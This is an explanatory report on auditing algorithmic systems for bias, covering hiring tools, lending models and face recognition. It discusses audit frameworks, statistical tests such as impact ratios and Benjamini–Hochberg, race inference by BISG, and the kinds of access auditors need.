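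Much of the method comes from older industries. In aerospace, engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, listing the ways a design could foreseeably fail so that they can prevent or prepare for those failures. Makers of medical devices keep a design history file, which records every stage of development and every known hazard. Raji and colleagues wanted AI developers to work similarly, and accepted that the process would be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

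The weak point is that the internal auditors check a product against the company's own stated principles, which critics had already called vague. A company with undemanding principles could easily pass its own audit. The auditors also report mainly to colleagues.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* bases its approach on financial auditing, where an independent auditor tells investors whether a company's accounts are reliable. Its "criterion audit" checks a system against public criteria derived from a law or standard. The auditor first learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. The company then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation, and drafts a report showing which criteria the system met. The company may correct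 factual errors in the draft before the auditor publishes it. A certificate records the outcome.

The paper applies this to New York City's law on hiring tools with 14 criteria. Eight cover the calculation of impact ratios, three cover who in the company is accountable for bias, and three cover whether the company has assessed the risks. The company must justify what it counts as a positive outcome, such as an interview or a job offer. The person accountable for bias must have real influence over changes to the product. The paper also recommends that the auditors of different sections talk to each other. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, whoever checks the impact ratios should ask whether the ratios reflect this.

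The two frameworks fit together fairly well, since an external auditor can use the documents that an internal team has produced. But checking documents is cheaper than testing the system, and an auditor who only checks documents may miss whatever the company failed to test. Companies can also shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper acknowledges this problem, which its writers know firsthand because they all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits. Financial auditors have four defined types of opinion, including a formal refusal to give one. AI auditors have no widely accepted equivalent, so a "pass" from one firm may not mean the same thing as a "pass" from another.

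### An audit of a public employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service. Galdón-Clavell also wrote the checklist and works for the audit company Eticas. An EU research project funded the work and limited it to bias and fairness.

A vacancy goes through seven stages. The employer sends a job description, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns matching profiles. The analyst shortlists candidates from these profiles, and the employer interviews candidates and hires.

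The agency kept no record of the keywords, the people the search left out, or the reasons analysts rejected candidates. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not reveal how the platform matches and ranks people. The auditors could therefore describe the risks at all seven stages but measure results at only some.

The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and had about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with the city's labour force, calculated impact ratios and tested them for statistical significance. She used 0.8 as a benchmark, noting that EU and Spanish law set no such figure. She then repeated the calculations within salary bands, sectors, age groups and contract types.

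Overall, the agency appeared to treat men and women equally. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists for particular kinds of job looked different.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
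| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, a ratio also just below the benchmark. Vacancies matched to women's profiles had minimum salaries averaging €1,147 less than those matched to men's, and 15 of the 20 sectors had a gap. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

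Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the model's output would have passed the system, but the reassuring figure in her evidence also includes the decisions of analysts and employers, because it compares people entering the process with people hired at the end. It hid the disparities because it averaged over different jobs and ages. Even a simple comparison of shortlisting rates would have shown a gap of about 6.5 percentage points in 2017, though only 1.3 points by 2022.

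A test of TalentClue's search alone would also have missed a drop in the share of women after the search, when analysts chose the shortlist. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlist. A test on the profiles in the database would not have shown that older people were missing from it.

The audit cannot establish what caused these gaps. It had no data on qualifications, skills or experience, so it could not compare equally qualified men and women. Older candidates may be absent only because someone removed them when preparing the dataset. Some of the smaller findings are even less certain. The shortlisting rate for non-binary candidates was less than a third of men's, but this is based on 285 entries, of which about 10 led to a shortlist. The paper also gives a total of 242 candidates from outside the EU and lists the share who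 reached employers as 0.077%, which would be less than one person, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Because of the gaps in the records, the paper recommends that the agency log search terms, collect data on qualifications, let analysts challenge exclusionary job requirements, and make access to evaluation results a condition of buying software. It also recommends continuous monitoring but reports no agreed repairs, second test or date for the next audit.

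### Testing the connections between components

Many of the agency's problems could have arisen where one part of the process handed over to another. Other industries audit these connections separately, through system integration audits, which test how components work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) explains these audits using the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Boeing changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots were not trained to deal with the resulting errors. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

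Such an audit can look at connections inside one system, such as whether patient records arrive at a diagnostic model in the wrong format. It can also look at connections between a system and its surroundings, such as how doctors use the model's advice when deciding whom to treat first. If two AI systems are connected, it might test whether errors in a language model's summary of a patient's history distort another model's estimate of risk.

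Davis and colleagues searched six databases in late 2024 and screened 4,259 documents, about a third of them duplicates. Only 58 covered AI audits that examined integration, and nearly two-thirds of those proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Few assessed the qualities most specific to integration. Six looked at whether components were compatible, five at whether a process had all its necessary parts, and four at who had the authority to oversee it. The review also cites a study of measures for responsible AI, which found that 57.3% of the measures applied to the model and 3% to the full system.

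These numbers cover published research, mostly academic, so they may undercount the checks that companies run privately. The reason for the neglect probably applies to companies too, since the parts often belong to different organisations, as with TalentClue and the agency. Only about a quarter of the 58 documents discussed involving outside vendors.

### What decades of testing look like in US lending

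US lenders have had to avoid discrimination for about 50 years, and have used statistical scoring for most of that time. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers credit in general, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test their models. Every interviewee at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair-lending team.

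Interviewees said that testing depends on a model's risk and follows no common timetable. Staff first rate each model's risk, with higher ratings for models that affect customers more directly. They review its inputs for protected characteristics and close substitutes for them, sometimes sorting the inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Models that approve loans or set prices get the fullest analysis, including impact ratios. The recurring pressure to test comes from government examiners, who can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint. Several interviewees worried far more about these examinations than about lawsuits.

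If a model shows a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory one that performs about as well. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time, retraining the model and checking whether the disparity shrinks. One engineer called this an old method that no longer works, probably because a complex model can reconstruct much of the missing information from other inputs. A few lenders instead build thousands of models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

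At many lenders, one team builds the models and another tests them for bias. Only the testers see data on race or sex, because lawyers fear that giving it to the developers could amount to disparate treatment. Sometimes the developers cannot see the test results either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Some lenders now let developers run an automated bias check, but one lender limits the number of runs so that nobody can work out the hidden data by trial and error.

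The fair-lending team usually only advises, and business executives decide whether to accept a fairer model. Much of the argument is about how much performance to give up for fairness. Some lenders accept no loss, and one outside specialist called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to make it fairer. Regulators never set a figure, which left some lenders room to improve their methods, while others mainly wrote justifications for disparities they had no intention of reducing. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data.

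The study did not include small lenders. Interviewees had reason to present their own compliance well, so their admissions of weak practice are fairly convincing. Even so, these programmes are more regular than anything the interviewees described in unregulated fields, and the interviewees credit the examiners for this.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has since issued a rule that removes disparate impact from the regulation implementing the act. The CFPB had already said in a memo that it would stop pursuing bias cases based only on statistics. It then proposed the rule in November 2025 and published the final version on 22 April 2026, with effect from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, and Black and colleagues note that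 courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself as prohibiting disparate impact.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs include businesses that help lenders find bias in their models, and so have a commercial interest as well as a legal argument. American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the plaintiffs did not seek a preliminary injunction to keep the rule from taking effect. In the interviews, which took place before the final rule, one lender's lawyer said that the bank would not review its models for discrimination at all without the legal risk. If other lenders think the same way, they will probably test less as examiners stop asking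 for the results.

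## How much data does an audit need, and what happens when group membership is unknown?

An impact ratio below 0.8 can arise by chance, especially in a small sample. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the next 200 applicants might produce 0.9. The usual check is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

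z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the combined selection rate. In the example, p is 0.44 and chance would typically produce a gap of about 7 percentage points. The actual gap is 12 points, so z is about 1.7. Auditors conventionally call a gap statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. The gap in the example is therefore not significant, but with 200 people in each group and the same rates, z would be about 2.4, which is significant.

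A result that falls short of statistical significance is only weak evidence of fairness. If the tool's true rates were 50% and 38%, an audit of 100 people per group would fail to detect the gap about six times in ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 270 people per group. Adding people from only the larger group doesn't help much. With 1,000 men and 50 women, the same rates give a z of about 1.7, which is still not significant. Comparing false negative rates takes more data because they depend only on the good applicants. If a fifth of applicants are good, the auditor needs five times as many applicants.

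In very large samples, trivial gaps become statistically significant. Selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of 2.0 with 20,000 people per group, although the impact ratio is 0.98. This is a good reason to require both a low ratio and a significant gap before reporting adverse impact.

### Small groups and repeated tests

An audit that reports results separately by race and by sex can miss harm to people in a particular combination of groups. For example, a tool might assess equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and recommend 60% of the Black men and of the white women, but only 30% of the Black women and of the white men. The selection rate would then be 45% for each race and for each sex, so neither comparison would show a disparity.

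Checking each combination would reveal the problem, but it leaves fewer people in each group. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) ran repeated audits on US census survey data and excluded groups with fewer than 25 people. Even above that minimum, the figure for the worst-off group tends to be too pessimistic, since the lowest of a dozen uncertain numbers is probably low partly by chance. When Tomar reran an audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of records, the worst-off group changed in 58% of comparisons. An auditor who names a worst-off group should therefore also report how often a different group comes out worst when the audit is rerun.

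Testing more groups or jobs makes false alarms more likely. If 20 tools are all fair and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction addresses this using p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value within its limit, and flags that result and every result ranked before it.

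| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without the correction, the fourth result would also count as significant. If the tests are independent, the correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5% or less. It also causes the audit to miss some real gaps.

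### Four million applications to one vendor

The largest study of a hiring tool in use shows how much an audit's results depend on which applications the auditor groups together. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, the candidate-screening company whose funded audit caused a dispute over independence. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

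Pymetrics has job applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. Employers usually reject the other applicants without further review.

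When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants. The impact ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani's team then tested every position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact where a group's impact ratio failed the four-fifths rule and the z-statistic was at least 1.96.

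| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. The tool recommends 70 of the Black applicants for the warehouse job and 30 for the finance job, and 50 of the white applicants for each. Overall, it recommends 100 of the 200 applicants of each race, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1. For the finance job alone, the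 ratio is 0.6 and the z-score is 2.9.

The real data were less extreme. Most positions did not show adverse impact, so pooling all positions diluted the adverse impact in those that did. Grouping positions by broad occupation still hid it everywhere except in architecture and engineering. Official guidance on New York City's hiring law nevertheless appears to let vendors merge data from several employers.

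The positions flagged after correction received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI gives this figure as 26% of Black applicants, but it counts applications, not people. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one flagged position was higher, at 30.70%, because some people applied to several positions and only one had to be flagged for them to count. Recommending Black applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most-selected group would have advanced another 11,513 of their applications.

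This happened even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. Academics who audited the company had confirmed that seven of its models were built to avoid adverse impact. A model that passes on development data can evidently still fail on actual applicants.

The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. The study compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, and choosing that group after seeing the results makes gaps look somewhat larger. The correction for testing many positions doesn't remove this effect. The effect probably explains few of the 136 flagged positions, since the same procedure flagged only 17 for white applicants. Many of the applications also came from outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force.

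Race was missing for 59.83% of applicants, partly because employers could choose whether pymetrics collected it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people affected, and they probably did, since they could not count anyone whose race was unknown. The effect on the share of positions with adverse impact is harder to predict, because positions with little data on race may differ from the rest.

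### People rejected everywhere

A vendor that screens for many employers can also reject the same person repeatedly. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none, although this was only about 21 of 522 people.

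Some people would be rejected everywhere they applied even if each decision were independent. If every position rejected 42% of applicants, roughly the average here, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this baseline more carefully by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to. The observed share of people rejected everywhere was above the baseline for every number of applications.

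The study also applied the calculation to an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the share rejected everywhere matched the baseline. The paper suggests that the excess at pymetrics may come from centralised screening. However, the fictitious CVs were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judged them separately would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it had no independent measure of applicants' ability, but its finding of adverse impact does not depend on such a measure.

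To find out whether every model would reject the same person, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through the other models. They obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. But people apply to a limited range of jobs. When the researchers drew positions from a plausible range for each person, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

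### Guessing race from names and addresses

The simplest remedy for missing group data is to ask people, but many decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Asking is also sometimes illegal. US lenders must record race for mortgages but are generally prohibited from collecting it for other kinds of credit, according to Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*.

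Auditors often infer race instead, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on the racial mix of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are white and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's white people and six in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the two figures for each race gives 0.6 for white and 2.4 for Black, so the estimated probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 2.4 ÷ 3, or 80%. This assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to location, which is false where relatives live near each other.

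The errors matter because they are related to the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods and two groups of 100 loan applicants. Group A is better off, but the lender slightly favours group B within each neighbourhood.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-income area | 49 of 70 approved | 24 of 30 approved |
| Low-income area | 6 of 30 approved | 21 of 70 approved |
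| Total | 55 of 100 approved | 45 of 100 approved |

The true gap is 10 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the addresses might assign everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood. The approval rates then appear to be 73% for group A and 27% for group B, a gap of 46 points. The gap is inflated because the auditor has counted group B's approved high earners in group A, and group A's rejected low earners in group B.

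It is better to count each person fractionally, so that a resident of the high-income area counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. This gives a gap of 18 points. Chen and colleagues show that the weighted method is accurate in a large enough sample if approval is unrelated to race among people with the same name and address information. The method exaggerates the gap if lenders favour the disadvantaged group within neighbourhoods, as in this example, and understates it if they favour the advantaged group. These errors are a problem for the many auditors who are looking for discrimination between neighbours.

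Two ways of estimating race from location were tested on about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded applicants' race. Assigning each person a single race overstated the racial gaps, while weighting people by their probability of belonging to each race understated them. The result also depended on how confident the auditor had to be before assigning a race. A 90% threshold left 63% of applicants unclassified.

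Regulators used BISG to help support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, though critics argued that it had exaggerated the disparity. In small-business lending, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG's errors instead reduced the measured gap in loan approvals by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the underlying gaps as 1.4 points with BISG and 2.3 points with race inferred from images, which is also an imperfect benchmark.

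Xin and colleagues separate two effects of mislabelling people's race, one that shrinks the measured gap between groups and one that widens it. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race to typical car insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. A version of the method that also uses first names labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white. If these errors had been unrelated to price, they would have shrunk the gap between Black and white voters' monthly premiums from $2.66 to $1.71. But the errors were related to price, and the measured gap was $3.42. The insurance data may exaggerate the widening effect, since prices in the study varied with address and the method uses address to guess race.

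Better statistical methods can reduce these errors if the auditor accepts other assumptions. One method corrects the estimate by assuming that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded factors are taken into account. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that the true gap generally cannot be determined without an assumption of this kind, and recommends reporting a range. In the loan example, if an auditor knew only each neighbourhood's approvals and racial mix, the gap could be anywhere from 94 points in favour of group A to 14 points in favour of group B. Such a range is often too wide to act on, but it narrows when names or other data predict race or the outcome more closely.

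### Keeping group data out of the wrong hands

A trusted third party could also collect people's race or sex and calculate the results without showing the company individual records. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that such data remains hard to access in practice. Someone also has to hold the records, which could harm people if they leaked or if an employer used them in its decisions.

The contract between pymetrics and the researchers' university required the university to encrypt the data, limit access to people who needed it, log each use and delete everything within 24 hours of the agreement's end. These precautions are sensible, but after the deletion nobody at the university can recheck the results without asking the company for the data again.

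Encrypted computation reduces how much data anyone has to see. *Blind Justice* (2018) proposed that a company and a regulator use multi-party computation, in which each side contributes secret data and both learn only the agreed result. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) describes a version for hiring. A candidate gives their race or sex to a trusted service, which represents it as a number and uses a random number to split it into two shares. If the candidate's number is 1 and the random number is 7, one party receives 1 + 7 = 8 and the other 1 − 7 = −6. Adding the shares and halving the result recovers the 1, but the protocol does this only inside the joint calculation, so neither party sees it. The service does see it, so candidates still have to trust the service.

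*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a LinkedIn system that combines several of these remedies. It uses members' own answers and BISG, and a two-party computation keeps the team running the test from linking members to their estimated race. The system adds random noise to the results, a technique called differential privacy, so that staff cannot identify individuals by comparing several tests. An advertising system in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also adds noise, and looks up race only for batches of users.

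None of this corrects a wrong guess about race. Noise also distorts results most in small groups. An error of five people can move the selection rate by 17 percentage points in a group of 30, but by less than 0.2 points in a group of 3,000.

### Asking fewer, better-chosen questions

An auditor who can query a model directly may be limited by the number of queries rather than the number of applicants. With random sampling, measuring a gap in selection rates between two groups to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 19,000 people per group when the rates are near 50%. Halving the margin of error quadruples that number.

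Active auditing uses earlier answers to choose each new query, so it needs fewer of them. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies models that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The auditor changes one input at a time to find the value at which the decision flips, which reveals the input's relative weight. For a model with 20 inputs, a few hundred queries might be enough. The auditor can then work out the model's decisions on any number of people without more queries. This amounts to copying the model, so a company might well object.

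In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) aim to learn only how the model treats one group compared with another. In the simplest case, each query contains one man and one woman. The owner answers 1 if the model approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them the same. The average of these answers over randomly chosen pairs equals the difference between the men's and women's selection rates.

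The auditor starts with a set of candidate rules, called bias probes, that predict the answer for any pair. The auditor draws a pair from a pool of people and checks whether the remaining probes agree about it. If they agree, the auditor already knows the answer and moves on. If they disagree, the auditor asks the owner and discards every probe that predicted wrongly. As the set shrinks, fewer pairs are worth asking about.

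The paper guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that the final probe will be wrong on at most a chosen share of new pairs, such as 1%. Each answer can be off by at most 2, so a 1% share would put the estimated gap within two percentage points of the true one, apart from any sampling error in the pool. The number of queries depends on two measures of how varied the candidate probes are. If both were 10, the formula would give about 110 queries, ignoring constant factors. For some types of model, the second measure, the multi-star number, is infinite, and choosing queries then has no guaranteed advantage.

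The guarantee also requires the auditor to know what type of model the owner uses, so that the correct probe is among the candidates. The auditor must know which group everyone in the pool belongs to, so the method doesn't help when group data is missing. It measures gaps in selection rates, not in error rates. The basic version relies on honest answers.

A second version tolerates some false answers by asking about many similar pairs and taking the most common response. The extra questions can cancel out the saving. With the paper's settings and 100 original queries, the formula replaces each query with about 33 questions if the owner falsifies 10% of answers, and about 850 if the owner falsifies 40%.

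Ajarra and Basu tested the method on models they had trained themselves, using COMPAS records, German credit data and student data. After 1,000 queries, its errors were generally much smaller than those of random sampling or of a method that reconstructs the model, although reconstruction had almost no error when it succeeded. On the COMPAS data, the error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method, a difference too small to matter to an auditor. The owner also reveals comparisons instead of individual decisions. This could make companies more willing to answer, which may be a more useful advantage than the smaller error.

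## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor who can only query a hiring tool can find out whether it scores a man's CV higher than an identical one from a woman. The auditor needs the employer's records to find out how many women the employer turned away last year. Auditors need different forms of access for different questions, so it makes sense to choose the questions before requesting access.

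| Access | What an auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as search results | Whether the visible results differ between groups | What other people see, and why the results differ |
| Black-box queries | Whether changing a name changes the decision, and error rates on test cases with known answers | Selection and error rates among real applicants |
| Decision records | Selection rates and impact ratios for real people, and error rates where someone recorded the outcome | Whether the recorded outcome is the right one, and often the cause of a gap |
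| Training data and documents | What the model learned to predict, which groups the data lack, and what the owner has tested | How the finished system treats people |
| Model internals | Which inputs drive the score, and whether the model can infer someone's sex or race | What recruiters do with the score |
| Staff | Habits that nobody wrote down, such as ignoring low scores | How common those habits are |

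Records of past decisions can be more useful to an auditor than access to the model. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from last year's list of applicants and decisions without knowing anything about the model, but not from a complete copy of the model with no applications. However, the records rarely show how many good applicants the employer rejected, because it learns how well people do the job only if it hires them. To estimate the false negative rate, the employer might have to hire some low-scoring applicants as a trial, or find another measure of ability.

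### The argument for looking inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need to do more than query a model. They want auditors to have white-box access, which would let them inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal calculations, and retrain it. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and the results of the owner's tests.

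They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test in full, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and the results depend on those guesses. Queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. Queries also test all the components at once, so an auditor who gets a harmless answer from a chatbot cannot tell whether the model behaved well or a filter blocked something worse. When queries do reveal a fault, they provide little information about its cause. The developer may then train the model on the failed examples and leave the underlying problem in place.

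An auditor with white-box access can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the output and use this to find a small change that makes the system fail. Without that access, the auditor has to search for such a change by trial and error.

An auditor can also examine what information a model holds. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries could only look for signs of pandering in the answers. White-box access would let the auditor train a second program to predict, from the chatbot's internal activity, whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If its predictions are no better than chance, the chatbot is probably not adapting its answers, though the second program may just be too simple. Accurate predictions would prove less, because a model can hold information that doesn't affect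 its decisions. An auditor could run the same test for sex in a hiring tool.

Documents help an auditor decide what to test. If they show that a developer trained a system on the judgements of an unrepresentative group, for example, the auditor knows which biases to look for.

The argument for access to a model's weights is strongest for rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that random queries would almost never hit. Most fairness measures are averages over many people, which an ordinary sample can estimate well, so an auditor measuring fairness would usually learn more from decision records than from the weights. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, found the bias in the health-risk software by comparing its scores with medical records. Casper and colleagues call for auditors to disclose what access they had, and this recommendation applies to any audit.

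*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and discusses when auditors need more. Queries work on any type of model and carry less risk for the owner than stronger access. An auditor can also use them to test situations that have not yet come up. The paper goes too far when it describes the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the same version, with the same settings, as the one people face.

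### Testing face analysis without permission

An outside test doesn't need the owner's agreement, so the owner cannot choose the question or suppress the answer. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial services that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The services were sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++.

In the two existing test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a system could score well overall while making many errors on darker faces. They therefore built a new set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's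 skin type using a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

"Gender Shades" calculated error rates for four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The worst product misclassified the gender of 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

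The photographs were posed and evenly lit, so the products might have done worse on ordinary pictures. Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. Because the researchers saw only outputs, they could not establish why the products failed.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, about two months before publishing them. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii after about 190. A repeat of the test on the same photographs in August 2018 showed how much the gap between each product's best and worst groups had changed.

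| Product | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, though they were still the highest of any group for every product. The companies did not have the photographs, so they could not have trained their software on them.

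The repeat test also included Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Nobody had measured these two companies' products in 2017, so they may have improved too, and comparing them with the three companies the audit named can't show that being named led to improvement. There is better evidence in the fact that all three named companies released updates within months, and the largest improvements were for the group the audit had highlighted.

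### Error gaps in face identification

Outsiders could test these products because anyone could buy access to them. Nobody can buy queries to a police database, so evidence on those systems comes mostly from official laboratories. NIST, the US standards institute, tests software that developers submit. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms included one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. False positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps when searching a whole database. NIST still publishes results by demographic group for newer products. Because products differ so much, a police force needs the figures for the exact version it uses.

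The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tested police systems with official cooperation. In 2023 it reported on the live face recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police. It found no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold, but Black people had more false positives at lower thresholds.

In December 2025, the Home Office published the laboratory's tests of a different algorithm, which UK police used to search a national database of images. The figures below are the share of searches that returned a wrong match when the person was not in the database, at one of the settings tested.

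| Group | Searches with a wrong match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm and that independent tests had found no statistically significant bias in it. The combined figure for Black people does not show the roughly 25-fold difference between Black men and Black women, so the lesson of *Gender Shades* about combinations of groups still applied seven years later.

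### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

The 2023 result shows that the same software can pass at one threshold and fail at another. An auditor therefore has to check that they are testing the system that makes the real decisions. A firm may present its system selectively, and even an honest firm may run different versions for different customers or update the model after the audit.

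The simplest safeguard is a log that records the model version, threshold, input and output for every decision. The auditor can rerun old inputs through the stored version and compare the outputs. This works only if the log is complete and nobody can edit it afterwards. Some systems produce partly random outputs, so the auditor has to compare many of them instead of expecting each one to match.

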